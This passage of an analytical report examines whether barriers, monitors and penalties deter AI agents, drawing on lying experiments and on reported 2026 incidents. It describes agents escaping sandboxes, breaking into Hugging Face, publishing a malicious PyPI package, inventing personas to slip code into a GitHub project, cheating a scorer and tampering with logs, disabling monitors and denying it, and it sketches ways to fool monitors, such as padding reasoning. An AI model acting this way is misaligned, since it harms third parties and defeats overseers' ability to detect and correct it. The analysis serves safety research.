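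The gap doesn't consistently grow or shrink with model size either. Judging by their names, the models have roughly 4, 9 and 120 billion parameters, and the middle one had the largest gap. The three models come from different developers and ran with different settings, so the comparison can't show whether lying gets easier or harder for larger models.

### What extra reasoning means for an agent

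Even if lying triples the reasoning needed for an answer, it may add little to the cost of a harmful plan. Suppose the savings agent would spend 2% of its reasoning tokens on questions about its savings if it answered truthfully. If false answers take three times as many tokens, its total rises by 4%. That increase is trivial compared with the time the agent saved by not looking for real savings, and each extra token costs less as compute prices fall.

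The extra reasoning might matter more as a detection risk than as added effort. If the agent writes out its reasoning, a monitor has more text to search for the plan. If the text is hidden, its length alone could still be a clue. Morales and colleagues note that OpenAI's programming interface withholds a model's raw reasoning from customers but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens it used. A company could look for questions on which its agent reasons for unusually long.

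This would be a weak signal at present. Morales and colleagues found differences between averages over many answers to the same questions, but did not test whether the count can identify a single lie. Answering a hard question honestly also takes more reasoning than answering an easy one. An agent that knew about the check could pad its truthful answers, just as people beat response-time tests by slowing down their truthful answers. Padding would use more tokens, but the agent might accept that if it hid the lie.

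### Models that reason before recommending a lie

Morales and colleagues required models to lie. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) instead let models choose between honesty and deception, and attached a penalty to honesty. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis. Correcting the manager means losing a raise, which the researchers varied from $1,000 to $100,000. The model recommends either giving the teammate credit or accepting the praise.

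The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash and open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families. For the open models, they first recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the two options immediately after the dilemma. Then they had the model reason before deciding, in some runs for a set length of 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences.

The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered at once, but this preference weakened as honesty required them to give up more. Reasoning made honesty more likely in every model family. Longer reasoning usually had a larger effect, though its length made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which people tended to be more honest under time pressure.

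Morales and colleagues fixed whether the models lied and found that lying took more reasoning tokens, whereas Yuan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning and found that more reasoning went with more honesty. Both results could occur if the models have a strong tendency towards honesty. An instruction to lie would then take extra reasoning to carry out, and free deliberation would tend to lead back to the honest option.

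The reasoning was a poor predictor of deceptive answers. Yuan and colleagues cut off the reasoning of Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model before it revealed a decision, then had Gemini 3 Flash predict the recommendation. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones, where guessing would give 50%. The reasoning often listed arguments for both sides and then ended in a recommendation to deceive. A monitor looking for a case for lying might therefore find none, even when the model writes a thousand words before deciding.

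Deceptive recommendations were also less stable than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues reworded the dilemmas, had the models answer again, and added small random changes to the models' internal activity. In each test, deceptive answers switched to honest ones more often than the reverse. The researchers call deception "metastable", meaning it holds until something disturbs it.

Part of this difference could be simple arithmetic. Suppose a model gives 80 honest answers and 20 deceptive ones, then answers the same questions again with the same totals. If 8 answers switch from honest to deceptive, another 8 must switch the other way. That is 10% of the honest answers but 40% of the deceptive ones. The deceptive answers of a mostly honest model will therefore seem less stable, whatever happens inside the model. This applies most directly to the repeated answers, and probably to some extent to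 the rewording and the random changes.

Two further tests are less open to this objection. In the first, the researchers forced a small Gemma model to give an answer after each sentence of its reasoning. They used equal numbers of cases where reasoning had changed its answer from honest to deceptive and from deceptive to honest. The model stuck with deceptive answers for fewer consecutive sentences than honest ones.

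In the other test, the researchers took a model's internal states at the end of two lines of reasoning that had led to the same answer, and moved gradually from one state to the other. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the answer held along every path between honest states but failed somewhere along about 15% of the paths between deceptive ones. A small Qwen model showed no such difference until the researchers added noise, and then only a modest one. Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers occupy narrower regions of a model's internal space, but the evidence for this is stronger in some models than in others.

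### Keeping a lie going for days

If each lie can easily fail, a long series of them should be very hard to sustain. An agent that has to make 50 false statements about its savings, with an independent 5% chance of reverting to the truth each time, would get through all 50 only about 8% of the time. One honest answer might expose the plan by contradicting the false ones.

But the 50 decisions probably wouldn't be independent. Yuan and colleagues' models started each dilemma afresh, whereas an agent in the middle of a fraud can read what it has already told the auditor. Repeating a false figure from an earlier report may be easier than inventing one. The agent also has more to lose by being honest after its first false statement, since a truthful answer would then reveal the lie. An agent that would have preferred honest work at the start may therefore prefer to keep lying once it has begun.

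Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what models recommend, which may differ from what a model would do under stress. Their models advised on someone else's raise and never had to forge anything or answer a suspicious manager. For a more direct test, researchers could give two copies of an agent the same accounts and have one find real savings while the other falsifies them. They could then question both for a week and count each copy's reasoning tokens, contradictions and confessions.

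Such a test would also have to account for memory. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for days often relies on notes and files. If it writes down which entries are false, a monitor can find the note. If it doesn't, it may later read its own forged ledger and take the figures as true. It then needs no effort to lie, because it is repeating figures it believes, but it may also act on them, for example by trying to spend the $40,000 that it never saved.

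## Controlled tests with safeguards switched on and off

OpenAI and Anthropic have run tests that bear more directly on barriers than the lying experiments do. After their models attacked real systems in 2026, the two developers recreated the situations with different safeguards or instructions, and the harmful behaviour fell sharply. It is harder to establish why, because a barrier can block a harmful plan, make it costlier than the honest one, or indicate to the model that the plan is forbidden. Only a fall caused by the extra cost would support the claim that added cost pushes AI systems towards benign plans.

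### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it puts around its products, to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. According to its technical report on the incident, production safeguards could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its earlier level.

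OpenAI changed the system prompt and the harness together. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Research models usually get a short, generic one, while the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools. One passage of the report refers to the Codex harness and another to ChatGPT's. The new prompt may have told the model that such attacks were forbidden, while the new harness may have closed off a route or made it more laborious. OpenAI could separate these effects by running the new prompt with the old harness and the old prompt with the new harness. Without those tests, we can't tell how much of the reduction came from making the attacks harder to carry out.

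The size of the reduction is also uncertain. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't report the model, the starting rate or the number of runs. A hundredfold reduction would leave one attack in 200 runs if the starting rate was 50%, but one in 10,000 if it was 1%. If OpenAI had seen 100 attacks in 200 runs before the change and one in 200 after it, the 95% confidence interval for the lower rate would extend to about 2.8%, so the true reduction could be as small as 18-fold.

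OpenAI tested two other production safeguards separately. Its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous cybersecurity work, would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe. That would have prevented the break-in but also stopped the evaluation. Anthropic's classifiers likewise flagged its own incidents within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions for the exercise. A barrier like this blocks the honest plan along with the harmful one, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer honest work.

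The other safeguard, auto-review, is more selective. A second model reads any action that needs elevated permissions before it runs, and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. OpenAI found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked. But the test used recorded actions, so it can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal.

### Signs that access was unauthorised

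Anthropic made narrower changes. Its model Claude Opus 4.7 was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a target machine and retrieving a secret. The exercise was meant to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. After failing against its fictional target company, the model found a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that instead.

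To assess this and three other incidents, Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the recorded transcript after editing what it had just read. A language model then graded whether Opus 4.7 went on to act against the real company.

| Edit to the transcript | Only read pages or user data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to get past a login | Any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
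| Domain record showing a years-old business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Banner saying that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Operator's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic doesn't state the number of runs, but every percentage in the two middle columns is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests 48 runs per condition or a multiple of that. If there were 48, the banner cut the number of runs with more aggressive actions from ten to one. Seeing no actions in 48 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. The totals include runs in which the model only read public pages, so they overstate how often it attacked.

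Neither the banner nor the note blocked anything or added effort, and Anthropic's description of them mentions no monitor or penalty. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, which would explain why the domain record made so little difference. It had rarely considered whether it had permission. When asked if it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. The fall therefore most likely happened because the edits made the model understand that access was forbidden, and it complied.

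Cost could still have played some part. An agent might infer from the operator's note that a secret obtained this way would earn no credit, which lowers the gain from the harmful plan. It might also infer from the banner that someone was watching. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the OpenAI and Anthropic results each come from a bundle of changes in one context, so neither validates any one technique on its own. That is a fair description of OpenAI's test, but Anthropic's edits were much closer to single changes. However, those edits came from one incident, and each rerun began with a model already well into its search for another target.

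Another set of reruns is harder to explain by cost. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic restarted it near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. All these figures are multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 reruns per condition, but even then chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall from 90% to 40%.

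In a session of almost 1,900 actions, three turns did little to change the payoffs or the risk, and the model could still read the reminder. An agent comparing the two plans would have had little reason to change its choice. Anthropic suspects that the model continued its course of action largely because it had already started. If so, a prohibition may need repeating even when the payoffs and risk haven't changed.

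Knowing that the harm might be real had less effect than a clear statement of scope. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, Anthropic showed it stronger evidence that it was on the real internet. The model then said 88% of the time, up from about 11%, that its target might be real. But it acted outside its sandbox, the exercise's isolated environment, about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet.

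### Blocked actions and an honest way out

Anthropic also examined a safeguard from its coding product that checks each proposed action and can deny it, giving the agent a reason. In the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, this safeguard would have denied between 7% and 66% of the model's actions. In a limited number of reruns that continued from a denial, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again.

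A denial that comes with a reason both blocks an action and forbids it. Either effect could explain why Opus 4.7 stopped, while for Mythos 5 the denial seems to have worked mainly as a block. Anthropic could separate the two effects by making some denials look like ordinary technical faults. If Opus 4.7 stopped only when it received a reason, the prohibition would matter more than the block.

In one rerun, Anthropic improved the honest option instead of obstructing the harmful one. An internal research model had lost access to its target when the target machine shut down partway through an exercise, so it could no longer succeed honestly. It then broke into a third party's system. Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the exercise, with an added instruction that if a fault had made the task impossible, it could end the task without penalty by giving a valid reason. The model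 gave up within four turns in every run restarted from the point where it found its target gone. It gave up within ten turns in only 40% of runs restarted from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet it had reached was real.

The threshold formula from the accounting example, (*B* + *L*) / (*G* + *L*), shows why such an exit could matter. If an agent's task is impossible, the benign plan is worth nothing, so *B* is zero. With *G* and *L* both at 100, the threshold is 50%. An honest exit worth 60 to the agent raises the threshold to 80%, so a plan with a 70% chance of success is no longer worth trying, even with the same monitor and penalty. However, the added instruction also told the model that stopping was acceptable, so the rerun can't show that the model was responding to the payoff.

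### What a success rate leaves out

AI control evaluations measure how much trusted monitoring and other safeguards lower the success rate of an attacker instructed to subvert them. That success rate is *P* in the threshold formula. It does not measure *G*, *L* or *B*, which also determine whether an agent would choose to attack.

Suppose that monitoring cuts an attacker's success rate from 90% to 30%. An agent that would gain 100 from a successful attack, lose 100 from a failed one and get 60 from honest work does better by attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%, so the monitoring would lead it to choose honest work. If the agent had nothing to lose and honest work were worth only 20, the threshold would be 20% and it would still attack.

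The success rate also leaves out effort. An attacker following instructions has no reason to save effort, but an agent with its own goal might. As with the falsified accounts, the more effort an attack takes, the higher the chance of success the agent needs for the attack to be worthwhile. Evaluators could report how many tokens and hours the attacker used, which would capture part of this effort. The value of the honest option is harder to measure this way because the attacker was told to attack.

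The developers' reruns measure how often a model attempts harm. If a model attempts harm in 1% of runs and 30% of attempts succeed, the harm occurs in 0.3% of runs. Multiplying the two rates can underestimate the risk, because an agent that weighs its chances will tend to attack when it is more likely than usual to succeed.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its visible reasoning can hide misconduct without ending it. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which such penalties made the reasoning harder to monitor.

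### From safeguards to a level of risk

Developers need more than a rate from one test to argue that a model is safe to train or release. Anthropic follows the UK AI Safety Institute in defining a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Anthropic adds that the argument would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

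In August 2026, while its largest planned training run was on hold, OpenAI said it relies on alignment to make harmful actions less likely, monitoring to detect them, and security to limit what a model can reach (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Suppose a model attempts serious harm in 1% of runs, monitoring misses 10% of attempts, and security fails to contain 10%. If the failures are independent, harm gets through in one run in 10,000. If whatever defeats the monitoring also defeats the security, harm gets through in one run in 1,000. The risk therefore depends on whether the safeguards fail together as well as on how strong each one is.

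This reasoning doesn't depend on deterring the model, because alignment removes the motive, security blocks the act, and monitoring lets people stop a run. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access. OpenAI also tests containment by having its strongest models try to break out of the training environment.

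To support its claims about monitoring, OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face incident through its expanded system, which it described in a post that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* dates to 29 October. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI expanded the system after it knew what had happened, and a replay can't show that staff would have stopped the run. They did not stop it after the June alert. A live case from September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

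Anthropic ran a similar check on part of the monitoring described in its August risk report. That monitoring would probably have flagged two of the three incidents the company studied in depth. Anthropic designed the monitoring mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, so the result is only indirect evidence about the danger the report focuses on.

OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders, but they cover only one stage of training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how alignment researchers build safety cases and proposes borrowing methods from established safety-critical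 fields.

Outsiders have checked only parts of these arguments. Redwood Research and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the earlier warnings, the hundredfold reduction and the October replay. OpenAI also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. OpenAI itself still decides whether the combined safeguards are sufficient. An internal safety group may review that decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

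Anthropic has given METR access to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, for an initial eight weeks. Lemieux and Abouzeid list METR's review as under way in their record, which runs to the end of September. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check Anthropic's interpretation of that incident. Outsiders would also need the Opus 4.7 transcript and Anthropic's edits to it to repeat the authorisation test.

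## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about barriers

While a rerun shows how one change affects a model at one moment, the original incidents show how agents dealt with barriers that nobody had set up for an experiment, such as a registry's list of blocked email providers or a programmer checking a stranger's code. Lemieux and Abouzeid analysed 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026. They required a first-hand source, such as a developer's disclosure, a government report or a victim's account, and excluded misuse directed by people. For each incident, they separately rated how sure they were that an AI agent had acted and how sure they were of the reason. They had high confidence about the actor in most cases, but about the reason only for an academic experiment on price collusion.

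Their main framework is routine activity theory, which holds that a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and nobody who could prevent it is present. Criminologists name three kinds of people who might prevent it. A handler controls the offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager runs the setting. For an AI agent, the developer is usually the handler, the target's security team is the guardian, and whoever runs the sandbox, registry or website is the place manager. The theory assumes the offender has a motive, so we can use it to find where a barrier was missing without settling what an AI wants, but not to tell whether that barrier would have deterred the agent or only blocked it.

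### Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could fetch software only through an internal repository, and a security tool monitored the research network. OpenAI had left out its usual product safeguards and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning.

The original network barrier held for about 18 days and the repaired one for about a day. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the repository, but by 26 May agents had succeeded. After they caused an outage in early July, OpenAI took the repository offline, withdrew the agents' shared login and blocked the routes it had found. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet by another route. One possible reason the repaired barrier failed sooner is that the model had trained in the meantime with the message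 board and the internet within reach, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of probing.

Hugging Face's security system combined the first signs of the intrusion into an alert, but rated it too low to call the team on duty. The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that was not part of the break-in. While investigating, its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and realised that the two companies might be looking at the same incident. OpenAI shut the evaluation down on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

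Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that every controller position was open at once. This is true of live oversight, since nobody read the agents' reasoning or acted on the alerts in time. It is less true of the network controls, which blocked several attempts and forced the agents to look for other routes.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents happened during seven runs of capture-the-flag exercises, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The only barrier between Claude and the internet was the exercises' misconfigured isolation. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access but did not specify which systems were in scope. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

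Barriers run by third parties caused the agents more trouble. To publish its malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account, which required an email address. The email provider required a phone number, which cost money. Mythos 5 tried several ways to get the money, and all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it.

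No overseer stopped any of the seven runs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and continued the attack. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped when it realised the target was real. That may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from the same point. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to end it, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to end the task seven more times, broke into a third party's machine, and stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

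The early Opus 4.6 had chosen the honest option, but a software fault made that option unavailable, so the missing barrier was hardly the main problem.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the first three incidents within six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief. The explanation matters for deterrence because a model that believes everything around it is simulated has no reason to expect a real penalty. In Anthropic's later simulations of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and in all of those runs it had described at least part of the situation as fake.

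### The 122 runs at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately removed some barriers. Like OpenAI, it wanted to measure the most that models could do, so it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

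In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The agent invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

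This is the clearest recorded example of an agent maintaining a cover story for real people. The agent had to invent identities, write messages that supported one another and later make corrections, none of which an honest contributor needs to do. The extra work didn't deter the agent, but it made the plan depend on convincing a sceptical person, and the plan failed at that step. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

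Getting around one barrier also exposed the agent to another. The agent evaded GitHub's restrictions, and the unusual traffic this produced set off an AISI security alert on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started on 25 July. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitor for the evaluation, and says one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

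AISI's sandbox separated the agents from the institute's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. They already had internet access and had little to gain by escaping, so we can learn little from this about how strong the sandbox was.

### Medicare and other public data

Some agents crossed a boundary while doing ordinary office work. The Indian Express describes an OpenAI agent that had to summarise public data on medical spending. When it couldn't access Australia's Medicare website by one route, it tried another. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity researcher at Monash University, told the newspaper that monitoring should have flagged a second attempt after a refusal. The article doesn't give dates for the access or its discovery, or explain what ended it, so the case can't be added to the measured delays.

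In a similar case, Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found traces of an agent that had tried to download a dataset from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A service that protects websites from automated traffic blocked the download. Within minutes, the agent was probing the site for weaknesses, according to Lemieux and Abouzeid. The probe failed, but the agent then got the same file from a server the institute used for testing.

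The file was public. The block was presumably meant to keep out bots, and it stopped the agent from getting the file in the permitted way, but the file could still be reached through the unprotected test server. The block therefore made the honest plan harder while hardly affecting the harmful one. Giving agents an approved way to download public data would cost the agency little and remove their reason to look for a weakness.

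### How long detection took

The table compares the time between the harmful activity and its discovery. For the Hugging Face break-in, this time runs from the day agents first got data out of the company's production systems to the day OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in.

| Case | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training run, September | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's expanded monitoring |
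| AISI's cyber evaluation | About 3 days | A general network alert |
| Hugging Face break-in | 9 days | An alert about other activity at OpenAI |
| Notes to conceal mistakes in OpenAI training | 6 weeks | A monitor covering 20% of samples |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | About 3 months | A search begun after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6 incident | About 7 months | Preparing transcripts for METR |

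A person who commits fraud for a year may still be stealing when the auditor arrives, whereas none of Anthropic's runs lasted more than about a day and a half. So although even seven months is shorter than the 12-month median for human fraud, discovery after three months can't interrupt the plan. It can only lead to repairs, retraining and an apology. The two victims that Anthropic had made contact with by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre drew the same lesson from AISI's incident. He told Infosecurity Magazine (*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*) that after-the-fact detection alone will not be enough.

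The gap between 15 minutes and six weeks looks like a strong argument for monitoring everything. The six-week case occurred while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved at Hugging Face. Copies of the model wrote themselves notes about hiding their mistakes, for use later in the same task. One proposed inventing historical data and being "transparent only if asked".

Low coverage alone probably doesn't explain why this took six weeks to find. If the monitor checked a random 20% of samples, the chance that it checked none of 20 such notes would be about 1%. Unless the notes were very rare, the monitor may have failed to flag some that it checked, or people may have been slow to act on its alerts. Checking every sample would not fix either problem.

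The two cases also differ in how hard they are to detect. Software can check whether a model has reached the internet, but a monitor has to understand a note about hiding mistakes. Anthropic found a related weakness when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. One that reads a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation, and a fast monitor can make the same mistake.

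An agent also must not be able to tamper with its monitor. TechCentral.ie reports that in October two agents doing coding work inside OpenAI disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour, and that one of them denied it afterwards. If an agent can do this with permissions it needs for its job, the monitor does almost nothing to make a harmful plan harder or riskier for the agent.

### Whether the agents bore any cost

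Lemieux and Abouzeid tested the incidents against the theory that offenders weigh costs and benefits, and found that only half of it applied. The agents compared options and switched tactics, but "the offender bears no cost; the developer, partner, and victim do." If this is right, barriers cannot influence these agents' choices by adding cost.

Investigating the agent incidents of 2026 has been expensive. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's review of its agents' activity covers 50 petabytes of data, or about 50 million gigabytes, and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expects the work to take months. Three months at that rate would cost about $45 million, not counting the cost of rebuilding systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face or the time spent by the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI has contacted. Anthropic's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed an incident, so the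 company had to widen it to roughly 481 million.

These costs also weaken deterrence. An agent risks being caught through its logs only if someone pays to have them read. OpenAI told ITPro that it is prioritising its review by the type and severity of the effect on outsiders (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Small harms are therefore likely to take longer to discover.

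But barriers did make the agents spend more effort. In its search for an email address, Mythos 5 took a series of steps that an honest programmer with a phone would have skipped. The record doesn't show any agent giving up because of the effort. There are two likely reasons, both due to how the tests worked.

The agents had no better use for their effort, because unused tokens expire at the end of a run and an agent gains nothing by saving them. OpenAI had also given some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, and it found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work. A tighter token budget might therefore prevent some harmful plans by leaving too little time for them, but it would also cut off long honest tasks.

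The other reason is that honest work often failed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. OpenAI reports that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This difference may be partly because agents spent longer on hard tasks and had more time to find the board.

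Added effort matters little when the honest plan is worthless, as the threshold formula shows. Suppose success is worth 100, a plan has a 70% chance of succeeding, and the agent loses nothing if overseers catch it. If barriers add effort that lowers the plan's value by 20 and the honest plan is worth nothing, the threshold is a 20% chance of success, so the agent goes ahead. If the honest plan is worth 60, the same effort raises the threshold from 60% to 80%, so the agent does the honest work. The incidents therefore mostly show the effect of added effort in cases where it was least likely to change a decision.

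AISI's runs are a partial exception. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. Those agents had an honest but difficult plan available, and the barriers did not deter them from the harmful plan enough to make them prefer the honest one.

The agents at Hugging Face do seem to have cared about one penalty, losing credit for a task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises METR and Redwood Research's investigation, reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to hide the cheating and get the scorer to accept it, including by tampering with logs.

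Most of this effort was unnecessary. According to OpenAI, most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. This belief added days of work to their plan, which is some evidence that perceived risk affects what agents do. But it led them to improve their concealment and eventually to go to Hugging Face for material they hoped would help. Because they saw no honest solution, a stricter scorer might only have made them try harder to deceive it.

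The concealment failed, as OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that its scorers and monitors read. It also found little sign that the agents were trying to fool people rather than software. This fits an agent that was pursuing a score and had not considered being shut down. Lemieux and Abouzeid likewise found no sign in the record that agents anticipated sanctions in the way classical deterrence requires. OpenAI later stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, but nothing suggests that the prospect of this had influenced the agents.

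About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the other 500 may have run out of time, but some refused, including one that wrote that breaking into Hugging Face was "clearly unethical". The agents that refused faced the same barriers as those that joined and had the same score to gain, so it is hard to attribute the difference in their behavior to the barriers.

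### What the record leaves out

Lemieux and Abouzeid's record includes only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed. They acknowledge that it therefore leaves out cases in which nothing went wrong and can't show how common the recorded behaviour is.

The public record includes only the attacks that agents attempted and overseers noticed. This distorts the evidence about barriers in two directions, and nobody knows which error is larger. Suppose 1,000 agents would have attacked an unprotected system, and a barrier leads 950 of them to do honest work instead. The record would contain at most the other 50, so the barrier would look like a failure. But if overseers noticed only five of those 50, the record would make attacks look ten times rarer than they were.

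Outsiders have already found cases that the developers had missed or not disclosed. ITPro reports that after OpenAI published its August report, six independent investigators told Reuters about ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's, that OpenAI's agents had used to leave each other messages. Transluce found activity by agents of this kind from March, when the earliest known activity had been from May.

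Most of the cases that became public happened under unusual conditions. Developers and evaluators had told the agents to attack something, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that its models were intentionally run without cyber safeguards, both in its own tests and in AISI's. A company using the same models with their normal safeguards would face different risks.

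Among the organisations in the main cases, only AISI has published how many runs could have produced the behaviour. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 is the number of runs it searched because Claude might have reached the internet, and OpenAI's figure of 1,200 includes only agents that used the message board. Readers can also use AISI's figures to compare models under the same barriers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
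|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal. The estimate is rough because the runs were not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

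AISI's count doesn't measure how effective a barrier is, because every run had open internet access and no classifiers. To measure that, evaluators would have to repeat the challenge with one barrier in place and publish both totals, including the runs in which nothing happened.

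## Whether the added cost shrinks as AI becomes more capable

A barrier that deters one AI model may not deter its successor. A more capable agent can forge an invoice faster and get past a monitor that would have caught an older model. But it can also earn more from honest work, so it may have more to lose. So whether the added cost shrinks depends on how capability changes the effort a harmful plan takes, the risk of detection and the value of the honest alternative.

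### How capability changes each part of the cost

Reasoning should take less effort as computing power gets cheaper, and the extra reasoning behind a cover story may already add little to the effort a plan takes. Cheaper computing power doesn't reduce other kinds of effort. Claude Mythos 5 couldn't get a phone number because it had no money, and the agent that attacked a GitHub project had to persuade a programmer who would have been just as sceptical if a faster model had written to him sooner.

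An agent with a limited budget also gives up honest work whenever it spends time on hiding. Suppose forging an invoice takes ten hours, and the agent could do honest work worth 2 in each of them, so it gives up work worth 20. If the next model does everything five times as fast, the forgery takes two hours, but each hour of honest work is now worth 10, so the agent still gives up 20. For such an agent, this loss shrinks only if models improve faster at forging than at their jobs.

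The risk of detection depends on how capable the monitor is relative to the agent. Suppose the risk per step is 2% when the two are equally capable, and is proportional to the monitor's ability divided by the agent's. A twelve-step plan then goes undetected 78.5% of the time. If only the agent's ability doubles, the risk per step drops to 1% and the plan goes undetected 88.6% of the time. If both double, the risk per step stays at 2%. If the monitor's ability quadruples while the agent's doubles, the plan goes undetected only 61% of the time.

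Trusted monitoring is vulnerable to this gap because the monitor is the weaker model. If developers keep trusting only the old model, the gap widens with every new agent. But cheaper computing also helps monitors. In the earlier example, a company's staff could read only 200 of about 1,000 alerts. A program that read all of them as carefully as the staff would raise the chance of detection from 16% to 80%.

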